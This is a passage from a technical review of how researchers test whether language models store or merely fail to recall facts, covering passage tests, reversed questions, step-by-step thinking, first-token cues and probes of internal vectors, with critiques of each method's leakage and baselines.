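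Part of this gap comes from the strict definition of "known", which requires the model to answer all four questions correctly. GPT-5 answers both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, but all four questions for only about 65%. So for roughly half of the encoded facts it does not "know" without thinking, it answers both direct questions correctly and fails only when the question is reversed. Someone who only wants to know whether the model can name the bassist of Love and Money would not count that as a recall failure.

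The Gemma 3 results need similar caution. Calderon and colleagues infer from them that size increases what a model stores without necessarily improving what it can access, but the share of encoded facts that a model recalls directly does rise with size in this family, from 6% in the smallest model to 24%, 37% and 47% in the others. Recall failures still rise from 13% to about 32% between the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions. Encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%, so the larger model has many more encoded facts to fail on, and recall improves too slowly to offset this.

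### What the passage can give away

The passages have a median length of about 100 words, and that text narrows the possible answers. Even a reader who has never heard of Love and Money can tell that the missing words are the name of a musician, probably a Scottish one. The main defence against such guessing is the rule that excludes guessable answers. The threshold also helps, since a model whose guesses vary will rarely be right in more than half of eight replies. Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.99, at which a single wrong reply fails the task, and the best models still encoded nearly all of the facts. But a model that infers the right answer from the passage every time would pass at any threshold.

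The smallest Gemma model read the same passages and passed the test on only 14% of facts, so the passages don't make the answer obvious to every model. Larger models can infer more from the same hints, so their rate could be higher. A better measure would come from passages about events later than the model's training data, chosen by the same rules. The model cannot have stored those facts, so its success rate would show how often it can infer the right answer from the passage. A score of 5% on such passages would barely weaken Gemini-3-Pro's 98% as evidence of storage, but a score of 50% would put much of the apparent storage in doubt.

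The test can also miss stored facts. Calderon and colleagues report that fewer than 0.5% of facts are known without thinking but fail both passage tasks, which suggests that misses are rare. But this is a weak check, because a fact counts as "known" only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The count therefore leaves out a fact that the model can state in answer to only one direct question and not in the passage tasks.

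### Rare facts and reversed questions

Because the passage test separates storage from access, it can show which kinds of fact models store but fail to state, including rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the 20% of articles with the fewest page views, with popular facts, taken from the 20% with the most. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The recall gap was much larger than the encoding gap in ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, for which encoding was the bottleneck.

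Earlier research mostly took poor performance on rare facts as a sign that models have too little capacity to memorise them. The new result overturns that interpretation for strong models only if the passage test is equally fair to rare and popular facts, and it may not be. If a model has stored little about an obscure subject, a paragraph about that subject supplies much of what the model needs to infer the answer, whereas a similar paragraph about a famous subject adds little. This leakage would make the encoding gap look smaller and the recall gap look larger. Running the test on passages written after the training data was collected, separately for obscure and famous subjects, would show whether the test is equally fair to both.

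Calderon and colleagues compared the article-like and natural versions of their questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect of wording after correcting for the number of tests. By contrast, BERT-large often changed its answer from one fill-in-the-blank pattern to the next. Either modern models are far less sensitive to wording, or screening for ambiguity had already removed the questions that wording would have affected.

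The direction of a question does matter. Researchers often explain the reversal curse (Berglund et al., 2024) by saying that training stores the link in only one direction. GPT-5 passed both reversed questions on 74% of the facts it encoded, compared with 82.9% for the direct ones. In the study's larger models, failing only the reversed questions was the most common reason a model was counted as not knowing a fact.

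The passage tasks have the same answer as the direct questions, so selecting encoded facts also selects facts that are easy in the direct form, which might bias the comparison in favour of direct questions. The gap remained when Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all facts, encoded or not, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

The paper's main argument that the reversal curse is a recall failure is that reversed multiple-choice questions are no harder than direct ones. If the weights held no link from Bobby Paterson to Love and Money, it reasons, the model should fail to pick the band from a list. The argument has a gap, because the list contains the subject of the original sentence. The options for the reversed question about Paterson are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that has stored only the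 direct fact can recall each band's bassist as it reads the options and choose the band that matches. Its success would show only that the weights hold the direct fact, which the passage test had already shown.

Whether the reversal curse is a recall failure therefore depends on what we count as the fact. If the fact is the event, that Paterson helped to found the band, then the model stores it but fails to retrieve it when asked in one direction. If (Bobby Paterson, band he co-founded, Love and Money) is a separate fact, the multiple-choice result doesn't show that the weights hold it. An experiment could test whether the forward link is enough to answer reversed multiple-choice questions, by training a model on invented facts stated in one direction and then asking it the reversed questions with options. If the model did well, the multiple-choice scores on real facts would be no evidence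 of a link in both directions.

### Time to think

Thinking is the most natural of the three aids, since the tester only has to allow it. The Gemini and recent GPT models in the study were trained to write intermediate text before they answer. Calderon and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1, which lacked this training, to reason step by step.

Among the models with special training, thinking recovered roughly 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know without thinking, and about 5 to 20% of the facts it had not encoded. The second range is less reliable for the strongest models, because they have few such facts. Gemini-3-Pro had about 40, of which thinking recovered about six. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Gemini-3-Pro's recall rose by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5's rose by 19 points on reversed questions and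 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from nine points to two. With thinking, models also failed to state some facts that they had stated without it, so the sum of all known facts slightly overstates what a model would get right with thinking turned on.

The tester supplies no part of the answer, so leakage can't explain the gains from thinking. That leaves three explanations. Thinking may make the samples more varied, so that more of them are right by luck. It may let the model infer the answer, or it may help the model retrieve a stored fact.

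More varied samples would raise the chance that at least one reply is right but would not make replies consistently right. Calderon and colleagues therefore estimated, for each question, whether at least a given fraction of eight new replies would probably be right. If two of the original eight replies were right, a new set of eight has a 90% chance of including at least one right reply, but only an 11% chance of including four or more. The question therefore passes if the test requires one right reply but not if it requires half to be right.

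In the models trained to think, thinking raised the number of questions that passed at every bar. Extra variety can't explain the increase at the highest bars. In three of the Gemma 3 models, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, step-by-step prompting raised the number that passed the low bars and lowered the number that passed the high ones, as extra variety would. If one of these Gemma models states a fact only after such a prompt, that is much weaker evidence that it stores the fact than the same result from a model trained to think.

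It is harder to rule out that thinking helps a model infer a fact instead of retrieving it. Calderon and colleagues point out that their questions need no chain of steps, and that thinking helps mostly with encoded facts, as one would expect if it aids retrieval. They concede that inference would produce part of the same pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the premises from which to infer it. A model that stores one fact about a subject tends to store others. For example, a model that has stored the Boardwalk gig was probably trained on a lot of text about Oasis, and can use what it learned to work out the venue. A fairer comparison would match encoded and non-encoded facts by how much else the model can state about the same subject.

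Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tried to separate the mechanisms experimentally. Using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right, they found that reasoning brings out correct answers to simple factual questions that are otherwise practically out of reach. Google Research's blog post on the work, also titled *Thinking to recall*, names two mechanisms. One is a computational buffer, meaning that each extra token gives the model another pass of computation before it has to answer. Filler text in place of reasoning also helped, though less. Filler contains no premises, so that part of the gain can't come from a written argument. The other mechanism is priming, in which the model writes down related facts that make the answer easier to retrieve.

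Thinking that primes the model works like the passage test, except that the model writes the passage itself and may get it wrong. Gekhman and colleagues found that the final answer was more likely to be invented when the reasoning contained invented facts, and that favouring reasoning whose factual statements were all true improved accuracy. A tester can read the reasoning to judge whether the model recalled the answer or inferred it. If the related facts would not imply the answer even to a well-informed reader, recall is the better explanation. If they lead to the answer step by step, as in "Oasis formed in Manchester, and new bands there played at the Boardwalk", the weights may hold only the premises and not the answer.

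Thinking can turn a reversed question into direct ones. If a model is asked which band Bobby Paterson co-founded, it can list Glasgow bands and recall the bassist of each until one fits. This uses only the stored direct fact, which may be one reason thinking nearly closed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions.

A model may store a fact even when thinking fails to bring it out. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four reasoning models on two sets of trivia questions, with and without an added instruction to think step by step. Such models don't need the instruction for mathematics or coding, but the tests showed that they don't do their best reasoning for recall by default. Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers improved their reasoning for recall. The paper argues that the right reasoning for recall is whatever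 brings the memory out, even if it isn't logical or readable. A recall failure in the five profiles is therefore a failure of one particular style of thinking, and training a model to search its own memory might move some of those facts into the "recall with thinking" column.

### The first token of the answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a language model the first token of an answer helps it produce the rest, as hearing the first sound of a word often helps people who have it on the tip of their tongue. They recorded the model's greedy answer to a question, then asked again with the first token of the correct answer placed at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on about 12,000 trivia and search questions in English.

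The start of the answer is a sensible place to intervene because the model is least certain there. Its probabilities over possible next tokens are most spread out at the first token of the answer, and the spread drops sharply afterwards. In Llama-3.1 8B, the spread at the first token separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the average spread over the whole answer.

The cue corrected 40 to 50% of errors in 13 of the 16 models, and the full range was from 21.6% (Gemma 3 270M) to 48.6% (Llama-3.2 3B). It also made some right answers wrong. For Llama-3.1 70B, it corrected about 1,430 of 3,058 errors and made about 390 of about 9,200 right answers wrong. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share that the cue corrected stayed about the same from 3 billion parameters upwards.

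Part of this comes from choosing between answers to which the model already gave some probability. In about two-fifths of the errors of Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, the right first token was among the likeliest ones that together hold 95% of the probability, but the model began with another. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), which shares several authors with the cueing study, describes this kind of error more generally by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that express the same concept. In a substantial share of the errors, the model gave the right concept a non-trivial probability and still answered wrongly, and this share rose steadily with model size.

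These errors differed from comparable right answers in how the model spread probability over different ways of writing the concept. Suppose "Oasis", "The band Oasis" and "Manchester's Oasis" have a probability of 15% each, and "Blur" has 30%. Greedy decoding starts with "Blur", although the model gives Oasis 45% in total. Further training to follow instructions had sharpened the probability distribution, and the effect was absent in models without that training. So the later stages of training, which Calderon and colleagues hope will improve recall, may also cause some of the failures.

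However, a model can give the right answer a non-trivial probability without storing the fact, as BERT-large's near tie between Rome and Florence for Conti's birthplace showed. A commitment failure shows only that the right answer was among the model's plausible guesses. To show that the weights hold the fact, the model would have to give the answer a higher probability for this subject than for similar subjects to whom it does not apply.

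### Whether the cue gives the answer away

Cueing a model with the first token tells it part of the answer. Sok and colleagues acknowledge that a model given "P" as the start of the name of the 1900 Olympics' host city may guess Paris even if its weights don't hold the fact. A token can also be much longer than a letter. For about a tenth of the English questions, the first token was the entire answer, and the headline results exclude these. But a token that is only part of the answer can still nearly give it away, as "Leon" does for "Leonardo", whatever the question.

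Several of their results could be explained by leakage as well as by recall. The gain grew with the number of characters in the cue, although it remained positive when the cue was a single character. In a multilingual test, cueing raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B by 20.3 points in English but 8.9 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. The cue corrected 65.5% of errors in which the model had ranked the right first token second to fifth, the highest rate for any group. It still corrected 30.3% of errors when the right token ranked below the thousandth place. Either those facts were stored but very hard to reach, or the cue supplied most of the information needed to answer.

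Simple controls show that a cue helps only if it matches the answer. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 points on average. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed almost nothing. When Sok and colleagues gave two Llama models the most likely wrong first token instead of the right one, accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points, even though a wrong token narrows the possible answers in much the same way. These controls don't address the objection that the right first token gives away part of the answer, since a wrong one reveals nothing about it.

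The comparison is more telling for errors where the correct first token was not among the model's own likely candidates. Giving that token corrected 40.4% of these errors in Llama-3.1 8B. Trying each of the model's own candidates, and counting a success if any led to the right answer, corrected only 24.8%. If the excess came from cues that identify the answer, it should be largest for first tokens that begin only one answer in the dataset. It was about 8 points for those, and 10 to 16 points for tokens that begin between 2 and 20 answers. This pattern favours recall as the explanation. But any guess would draw on all the names in the model's training data, so a token's rarity in a dataset of a few thousand answers is only a rough guide to how much it reveals.

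Sok and colleagues also compared cueing with thinking, which involves no hint. For each question that Llama-3.1 8B had got wrong, they drew 16 samples of step-by-step reasoning and counted the question as solved if any sample was right. This solved 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, against 59% of all errors. For the 70B model the figures were 62% and 47%. Sok and colleagues present this as the criterion by which Calderon and colleagues mark a fact as encoded, but that encoding test excludes thinking. Requiring only one success in 16 is also lenient, since a model that guesses right a tenth of the time would pass on 81% of questions. The cue and the 16 attempts would both probably correct errors where the answer is easy to guess, so the overlap can arise even if the model hasn't stored the facts.

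Their best answer to the objection is the crossed-cue control, which uses only questions where the right start was not among the model's likely candidates.

1. Sort the questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a date.
2. Pair questions of the same type. For illustration, take the host city of the 1900 Olympics (Paris) and that of 1908 (London).
3. Choose the pairs so that, before any cue, the model gives both starts about the same probability for each question. The main analysis keeps only cases where the two differ by a factor of at most 2.7.
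4. Ask each question twice, once with its own start and once with its partner's. "P" is then the right cue for 1900 and the wrong one for 1908, and "L" the reverse.
5. Compare how confidently the model continues after each start, measured by how concentrated its probabilities are over the rest of the reply.

If the cue only supplied information, the model should continue from "P" and from "L" with equal confidence, so it should continue the right start more confidently half the time. It did so between 60 and 67% of the time. Tokens with fixed continuations, like "Leon", can't produce the difference, because every start serves once as the right cue and once as the wrong one. The table also gives the model's exact-match accuracy without a cue, with whichever of the two starts it continued more confidently, and with the right start.

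| Model | Right start continued more confidently | No cue | Start chosen by confidence | Right start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

So some of what the cue brings out was in the weights, though how much is less clear. If the model always favoured the right start for facts it had stored and chose at random for the rest, a rate of 60 to 67% would mean that it had stored between a fifth and a third of the facts. The control therefore shows that storage plays a part across thousands of questions, but not whether the model has stored any particular fact, because a random choice would be right half the time.

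The preference for the right start could also come from partial knowledge, because matching by type leaves many hints in place. If a question asks for a French composer and its partner for a German physicist, "Claude" suits the first better than "Werner" does, and a model that knows only that Claude is a French name may continue it with more confidence. Sok and colleagues repeated the control on Llama-3.1 8B with finer types, such as city instead of place. Taking both questions together, the right starts won in 68.8% of pairs, only slightly fewer than the 72.2% with the broader types. This addresses the objection for differences like city versus country, but not for nationality or period. Pairing French composers of the same generation would control for both, much as asking about other Dutchmen of his time would for Adriaan Pauw's birthplace. Cueing the answers to questions about invented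 people would estimate leakage directly, because the weights can't contain those answers.

Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B complete an answer to each question from every letter of the alphabet and every digit, 36 starts in all, and picked the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. At least one of the 36 answers was right for 64.2% of questions, but picking the most probable one improved on greedy decoding by only 2.1 points. When the model's own first character was wrong, its confidence in the answer continued from the right character was above the median of the other 35 in 82.7% of cases, but above its confidence in the answer continued from its own first character in only 39.9%.

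## Reading an attribute out of the subject's representation

The tests so far judge a model by its answers and the probabilities it gives them. Another approach is to examine its internal vectors, which may contain traces of a fact the model doesn't state. For example, a model might answer "guitar" when asked which instrument Bobby Paterson of Love and Money plays, even though its vector at "Paterson" resembles its vectors for other bassists' names. Researchers look for such traces with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal vectors.

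For a given relation and layer, an attribute is *decodable* from the subject representation if a probe trained on some subjects predicts the object for other subjects better than is possible without the vectors. Decodability describes a relation across a group of subjects. If a probe predicts the right instrument for 70% of musicians it was not trained on, their vectors carry information about instruments. But the probe might have given the right answer for Paterson even without information from Paterson's vector.

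### How to run the test

1. Choose a relation and collect subjects whose objects are on record, such as musicians and the instruments they play.
2. Put each name into a neutral prompt and run the model. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, use "This document describes" followed by the name, because the vector at the first position of a prompt often has biases of its own.
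3. Save the vector at the last token of the name, after one layer.
4. Divide the subjects into a training group and a test group, with no subject in both.
5. Train the probe. A linear probe gives each possible answer c the score w(c) · h + b(c), where h is the saved vector, and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts w and b.
6. Count how many test subjects the probe gets right, and compare this with the score for always giving the most common answer.
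7. Repeat for the other layers. Use a third group of subjects to pick the best layer, because picking it on the test subjects would inflate its score.

The prompt doesn't mention instruments, so the vector at "Paterson" is the same whichever attribute the tester wants to read. That vector has to encode all of his attributes, and the training labels determine which one the probe extracts.

In an example with invented numbers, a tester trains a probe on 800 musicians and tests it on 200 others. Of the 200, 90 play guitar, 40 drums, 40 bass and 30 piano. Always answering "guitar" is right 45% of the time, so the probe has to beat 45%, not the 25% expected from guessing among the four instruments at random. It scores 52% at layer 0 (the vectors before the first layer), 61% at layer 10, 70% at layer 20 and 66% at layer 30.

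The layer 0 score is a useful second baseline because the vector at the last token reflects little more than the token itself, so the probe can use only the end of the name. The further 18 points at layer 20 come from what the model's layers added. Some of that gain may be recalled facts, and some may be better guessing, because by then the vector combines all the tokens of the name. The probe may also have learned part of the answer by itself, which researchers measure with control tasks that have arbitrary labels.

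### Attributes in real models

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, ran this test at every layer of five models, with 42 relations and 4,610 subjects. They trained a separate probe for each relation on 80% of the subjects. Each probe predicts the vector that the model uses in its last step to compute the probability of the answer's first token, rather than choosing from a list. The prediction is right if it matches that token better than any other in the vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

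The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the correct token's rank, so a token ranked first scores 1 and a token ranked tenth scores 0.1.

| Subjects | Number | Reciprocal rank, layer 0 | Reciprocal rank, best layer | Best layer | Right token first, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 28 | 65.1% |
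| Companies | 1,312 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 24 | 51.0% |
| Buildings | 1,662 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 32 | 46.2% |
| Films | 442 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 28 | 40.4% |
| Programming languages | 328 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 8 | 47.5% |

In all five models and all five categories, the best layer beat layer 0. But layer 0 already did well, especially for programming languages, probably because a language's file extension can often be guessed from its name. The relations for people include gender, main language and country of birth, which can also often be guessed from a name. The gain over layer 0 is therefore better evidence than the full score that the model holds facts about these subjects. The full score is also slightly too high, because Ravfogel and colleagues picked the best layer on the same subjects they used for scoring.

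In a repeat of the test on T-REx, a dataset that aligns Wikipedia text with a database of facts, the probes put the right token first for 53 to 55% of facts in three models, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The test included only facts for which the answer's first token was among the model's top three predictions, so it doesn't show whether the probes work when the model ranks that token lower.

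An attribute can also be decodable when the model has never stored it. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tried to predict economic statistics from the vectors of Llama 3 8B. Their data included 3,142 US counties and 1,986 listed firms. They gave Llama prompts such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and trained a linear model on the vector at the last token. The training and test counties came from different states, so the linear model could not succeed by learning state averages.

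For common statistics such as population, the model's written answers were at least as good as the linear model's predictions. For rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the linear model ranked counties far more accurately. But it did not reproduce exact values, whereas the written answers gave the exact population of many large counties. Buckmann and colleagues attribute the linear model's better rankings to generalised knowledge. A language model that did not see the mortgage figure for Orange County in training can still represent it as a rich suburban place, and the linear model can learn that such places have few overdue mortgages. The linear model can therefore rank the county well even if the triple (Orange County, share of mortgages overdue, the 2019 figure) is not in the language model's weights.

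The same can happen with attributes that are not numbers. A probe that predicts a musician's instrument may be using his genre, nationality or the period when he was active. Checking how well these predict the instrument without the model's vectors would show how much this matters.

### The attribute rate

The attribute rate needs no trained probe, so it cannot learn any labels. Geva and colleagues used it to find that almost half of a subject's top 50 tokens, not counting common words and fragments, also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The token embeddings (layer 0) gave much lower rates. Even the best token in each name averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, so the layers add words related to the subject.

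A high rate of related tokens doesn't show that the vector contains the answer to a given question. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". They look like a list for Southeast Asian statesmen in general. To measure how specific they are to him, a tester could count how many of his 50 tokens also occur in the paragraphs about another statesman from the region. A low rank for the answer doesn't show that the model can't produce it, since even the answers that the model got right ranked only about 1,000th on average.

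### Estimating accuracy from the name alone

Gottesman and Geva train a probe to estimate how many questions about a subject the model will answer correctly, using only the subject's name. They took 3,472 subjects from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and made an average of 5.3 questions about each. The training label for a subject is the share of its questions that the model got right. The probe, called KEEN, uses the average of the subject's vectors from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model, rescaled so that each number lies between 0 and 1:

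estimated accuracy = σ(θ · z)

Here z is the averaged vector, θ contains the probe's learned weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

In six models, the probe's estimates for subjects it was not trained on had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's actual accuracy, so they account for between a third and just under half of the variation between subjects. Views of the subject's Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with accuracy, so KEEN is measuring more than how famous the subject is.

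The estimate may partly reflect the kind of subject. Gottesman and Geva trained a version of KEEN on the ranking of the vocabulary, which shows which tokens raise the estimate. In Pythia 12B, these include "Senator" and "Players". Three football clubs, including Aston Villa, and the film *Moneyball* had a strong signal for "Players" and accuracies of 0.60 to 0.75, compared with an average of 0.35. Answers to questions about football clubs may be easier to guess, because questions like "What sport does Aston Villa play?" and "What country is Aston Villa from?" require little knowledge of the club. Comparing subjects of the same kind would remove this advantage.

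Gottesman and Geva also point out that KEEN doesn't identify which facts are missing. It can estimate that a model will be 55% accurate about Napoleon, but not that the model can't name his military academy. KEEN has a more basic limit as a test of storage, because its training labels record whether the model answered correctly. A low estimate means that the model will probably fail to state facts about the subject, whether it lacks them or cannot recall them.

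### Testing subjects that the model gets wrong

To find recall failures, a tester needs to know whether the probe can find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. The most direct design trains the probe only on questions the model answers correctly and tests it on questions the model gets wrong.

1. Ask the model about every subject, and sort the subjects by whether the answer was right.
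2. Train the probe only on subjects that the model got right. Their vectors are the most likely to carry the attribute, so the probe learns how the model represents an attribute that it can state.
3. Apply the probe, without further training, to the subjects that the model got wrong.
4. Count how often the probe gives the true answer, how often it repeats the model's wrong answer, and how often it gives some other answer.

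In the probe's training examples, the true answer and the model's answer are always the same, so the probe can't learn to favour one over the other. They differ only for the facts the model failed to state. If the probe repeats the model's wrong answer, the error is probably already in the subject's vector. If it gives the true answer more often than guessing would, the fact may be stored.

The baseline has to be recalculated for the failures. Suppose the model in the invented example answers "guitar" whenever it is unsure, and gets 80 of the 90 guitarists right but only 40 of the other 110 musicians. The 80 failures are then 10 guitarists, 24 drummers, 30 bassists and 16 pianists. If the probe is right for 34 of them, it scores 42.5%. Always answering "bass" would score 37.5%, so the probe is ahead by only four musicians, which could easily be chance. Its score would look impressive if compared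 with always answering "guitar", which would score only 12.5% on the failures.

Models tend to get obscure subjects wrong, and a probe trained on the vectors of famous musicians may not work on those of obscure ones, even if both carry the attribute. A tester could reduce this problem by training the probe on the most obscure subjects that the model gets right.

No published study seems to have run exactly this test on facts about named subjects, but several come close. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes that could predict the first digit of the correct sum even when the model's own answer was wrong. The paper raises the objection that the probes may have found the two numbers in the vectors and learned to add them. A version of this objection applies to facts too, because a probe can't calculate a musician's instrument from his name but can infer it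 from his other attributes.

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) examined wrong answers without training a probe. They put about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries from ParaRel to three models. For each error, they used the output of each layer's MLP at the subject's last token to rank the vocabulary, then looked up the true answer's rank. If it was in the top 1% in at least one layer, they classed the error as a failure to extract the answer, and otherwise as a failure to add enough knowledge about the subject.

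| Model | Accuracy | Errors with the true answer in the top 1% | Errors without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 69.8% | 30.2% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 32.7% | 67.3% |

The test is too easy to pass to show that Llama-2 stores the answer to 78% of the questions it gets wrong. An answer passes if it ranks in the top 1% of the vocabulary, or 320 tokens, in any one of 32 layers. A random token would pass between 1% and 32% of the time, depending on how much the layers' rankings overlap, and a plausible wrong answer would pass much more often. For the composer Conti, born in Florence, the top 320 tokens might well include Rome, Naples and Milan along with Florence. The missing comparison is how often other objects of the same type reach the top 1% for the same subject.

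The difference between GPT-J and Pythia is also suspicious. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general world knowledge, but it answered slightly more questions correctly than Pythia did. GPT-J may rank lower only because the method reads its middle layers less accurately, since it applies a step to them that the model normally applies only after its last layer.

Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, used the subject's vector to predict when GPT-J would answer wrongly. Their method, REMEDI, learns to turn a phrase such as "is located in London" into a vector. During training, it adds this vector to the subject's own and checks whether the model then writes text that fits the phrase. They trained it this way because a probe can find information that has no influence on the model's output. To test a fact, they compared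 the subject's vector with the vectors for a true phrase ("is located in London") and a false one ("is located in Arizona"), and predicted an error if the false one matched better.

They report the φ coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance.

| Method | φ |
|---|---|
| REMEDI on a GPT-J with random weights | 0.09 |
| Probe trained on true facts | 0.21 |
| REMEDI | 0.26 |
| Probe trained on the model's own answers | 0.43 |
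| Classifier trained on which answers were wrong | 0.93 |

The trained model's vectors only weakly predict which facts the model will get right. The vector often favours the true phrase when the model gives a wrong answer, or the false phrase when its answer is right. Some of these mismatches could be recall failures and others mistakes by REMEDI, but the φ coefficient doesn't distinguish them.

The clearest case of a model answering wrongly while its vectors stay intact comes from Gottesman and Geva. They trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. The model's accuracy on other subjects fell, but KEEN's estimates hardly changed. For 85 of those other subjects, chosen because accuracy had fallen without a matching fall in the estimate, average accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the estimate went from 0.46 to 0.49.

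To check whether the facts were still stored, they took the subject's vectors from an intermediate layer and patched them into the next-to-last layer of the same model, skipping the layers between. Accuracy rose by 0.24, to within 0.01 of its level before the extra training. So the later layers were keeping the model from stating facts that its subject vectors still carried. The model had been able to state most of these facts before, so it was already likely to have them stored. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens with facts that a model has never stated.

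### Why a probe can miss a stored fact

A probe can fail to find an attribute that the weights hold, for several reasons that have nothing to do with storage.

An ordinary classifier can only give answers that appeared in its training labels. If none of the 800 training musicians plays the harp, it will get every harpist wrong. The problem is worst for relations such as spouses, where each subject has its own object. A test subject's spouse will almost never be among the training answers, so the classifier will score close to zero however much the model has stored. Gekhman and colleagues, who include questions about spouses, avoid the problem by giving their probe the question together with a candidate answer. Probes that choose from a fixed list work best on relations with few possible objects, where the right object is also easiest to guess.

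Ravfogel and colleagues show that a probe can handle unique objects if it predicts the answer's vector. They trained a one-layer model on random facts about 4,096 subjects, in which no two subjects had the same object for the same relation. When the vectors were long enough, the probe could read the objects of unseen subjects from the subjects' vectors almost perfectly. Since the facts were random, the probe could not guess them from names. But in pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues score only the first token of the answer. For a spouse called John Smith, that may be "John", which a probe could get right by always giving a common first name.

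The probe may also be applied to the wrong layer. In a second version of the experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues fixed each subject's starting vector at random values and trained only the rest of the model. With long enough vectors, this model also learned every fact, but a probe on the starting vectors did no better than chance because the facts were in weights that the model applies later. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer ranged from 8 for programming languages to 32 for buildings, so a tester who tries only one layer will underestimate what the model stores for some relations. The right place also varies between model families. Choe and colleagues found that attention in the early layers contributes to recall at the subject's last token in DeepSeek models as well as in Qwen.

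Even at a suitable layer, a probe can miss many facts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained another one-layer model, this time on about 184,000 sentences about the 4,610 real subjects, until it completed 99.4% of a sample correctly. Their probe ranked the correct first token highest for 71% of unseen subjects at layer 0 and for 52% after the model's only layer. The model could state nearly all of these facts, so treating each miss as a missing fact would have been wrong for at least a quarter of them.

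The model may also form the answer at a different token. In every dataset except the one on firms, Buckmann and colleagues got better predictions from prompts that named the statistic than from prompts with only the name of the place. A vector saved before the model processes the question can therefore lack information that the model adds afterward.

Geva and colleagues measured how much GPT-2 depends on reading the subject. Attention at the final token produced the model's answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of questions, and for 30.2% when they blocked the final token from attending to the subject's tokens. In those remaining cases, the answer may have reached the final token through other words in the prompt that had already drawn on the subject, or the model may have guessed it from the relation. If it came through the other words, a probe on the subject's last token could miss a fact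 that the model had recalled correctly.

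## How much of the answer the probe supplies

A probe can also make the opposite mistake and credit a language model with facts that the probe learned from its own training labels. The reasoning from a probe's success to a stored fact goes like this:

1. A probe trained on some subjects gives the right object for subjects outside its training set.
2. The probe could not have done this from its training labels and the subjects' names alone.
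3. So the model's weights supplied the information, and the model stores these facts.

Premise 1 is a measurement, but premise 2 is an assumption about the probe that can fail in three ways. The probe may have memorised labels, which helps whenever a name, or part of one, appears in both the training and test sets. It may have learned a pattern that also holds for new subjects, such as that people with Italian names usually come from Italy. Or the vector may only identify the subject, while the probe stores which object goes with each subject. A linear probe can do this only for subjects in its training set, but a probe that is itself a language model may store facts about millions of others.

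### Control tasks

Researchers first met this problem in studies of grammar, when they trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The probes did very well. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of that success a probe could achieve by memorising.

1. List every distinct word in the text.
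2. Give each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, drawing common tags more often than rare ones.
3. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever its role in the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective everywhere.
4. Train a probe of the same kind on these labels and score it on new sentences.

ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so the probe can only get them right by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

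selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

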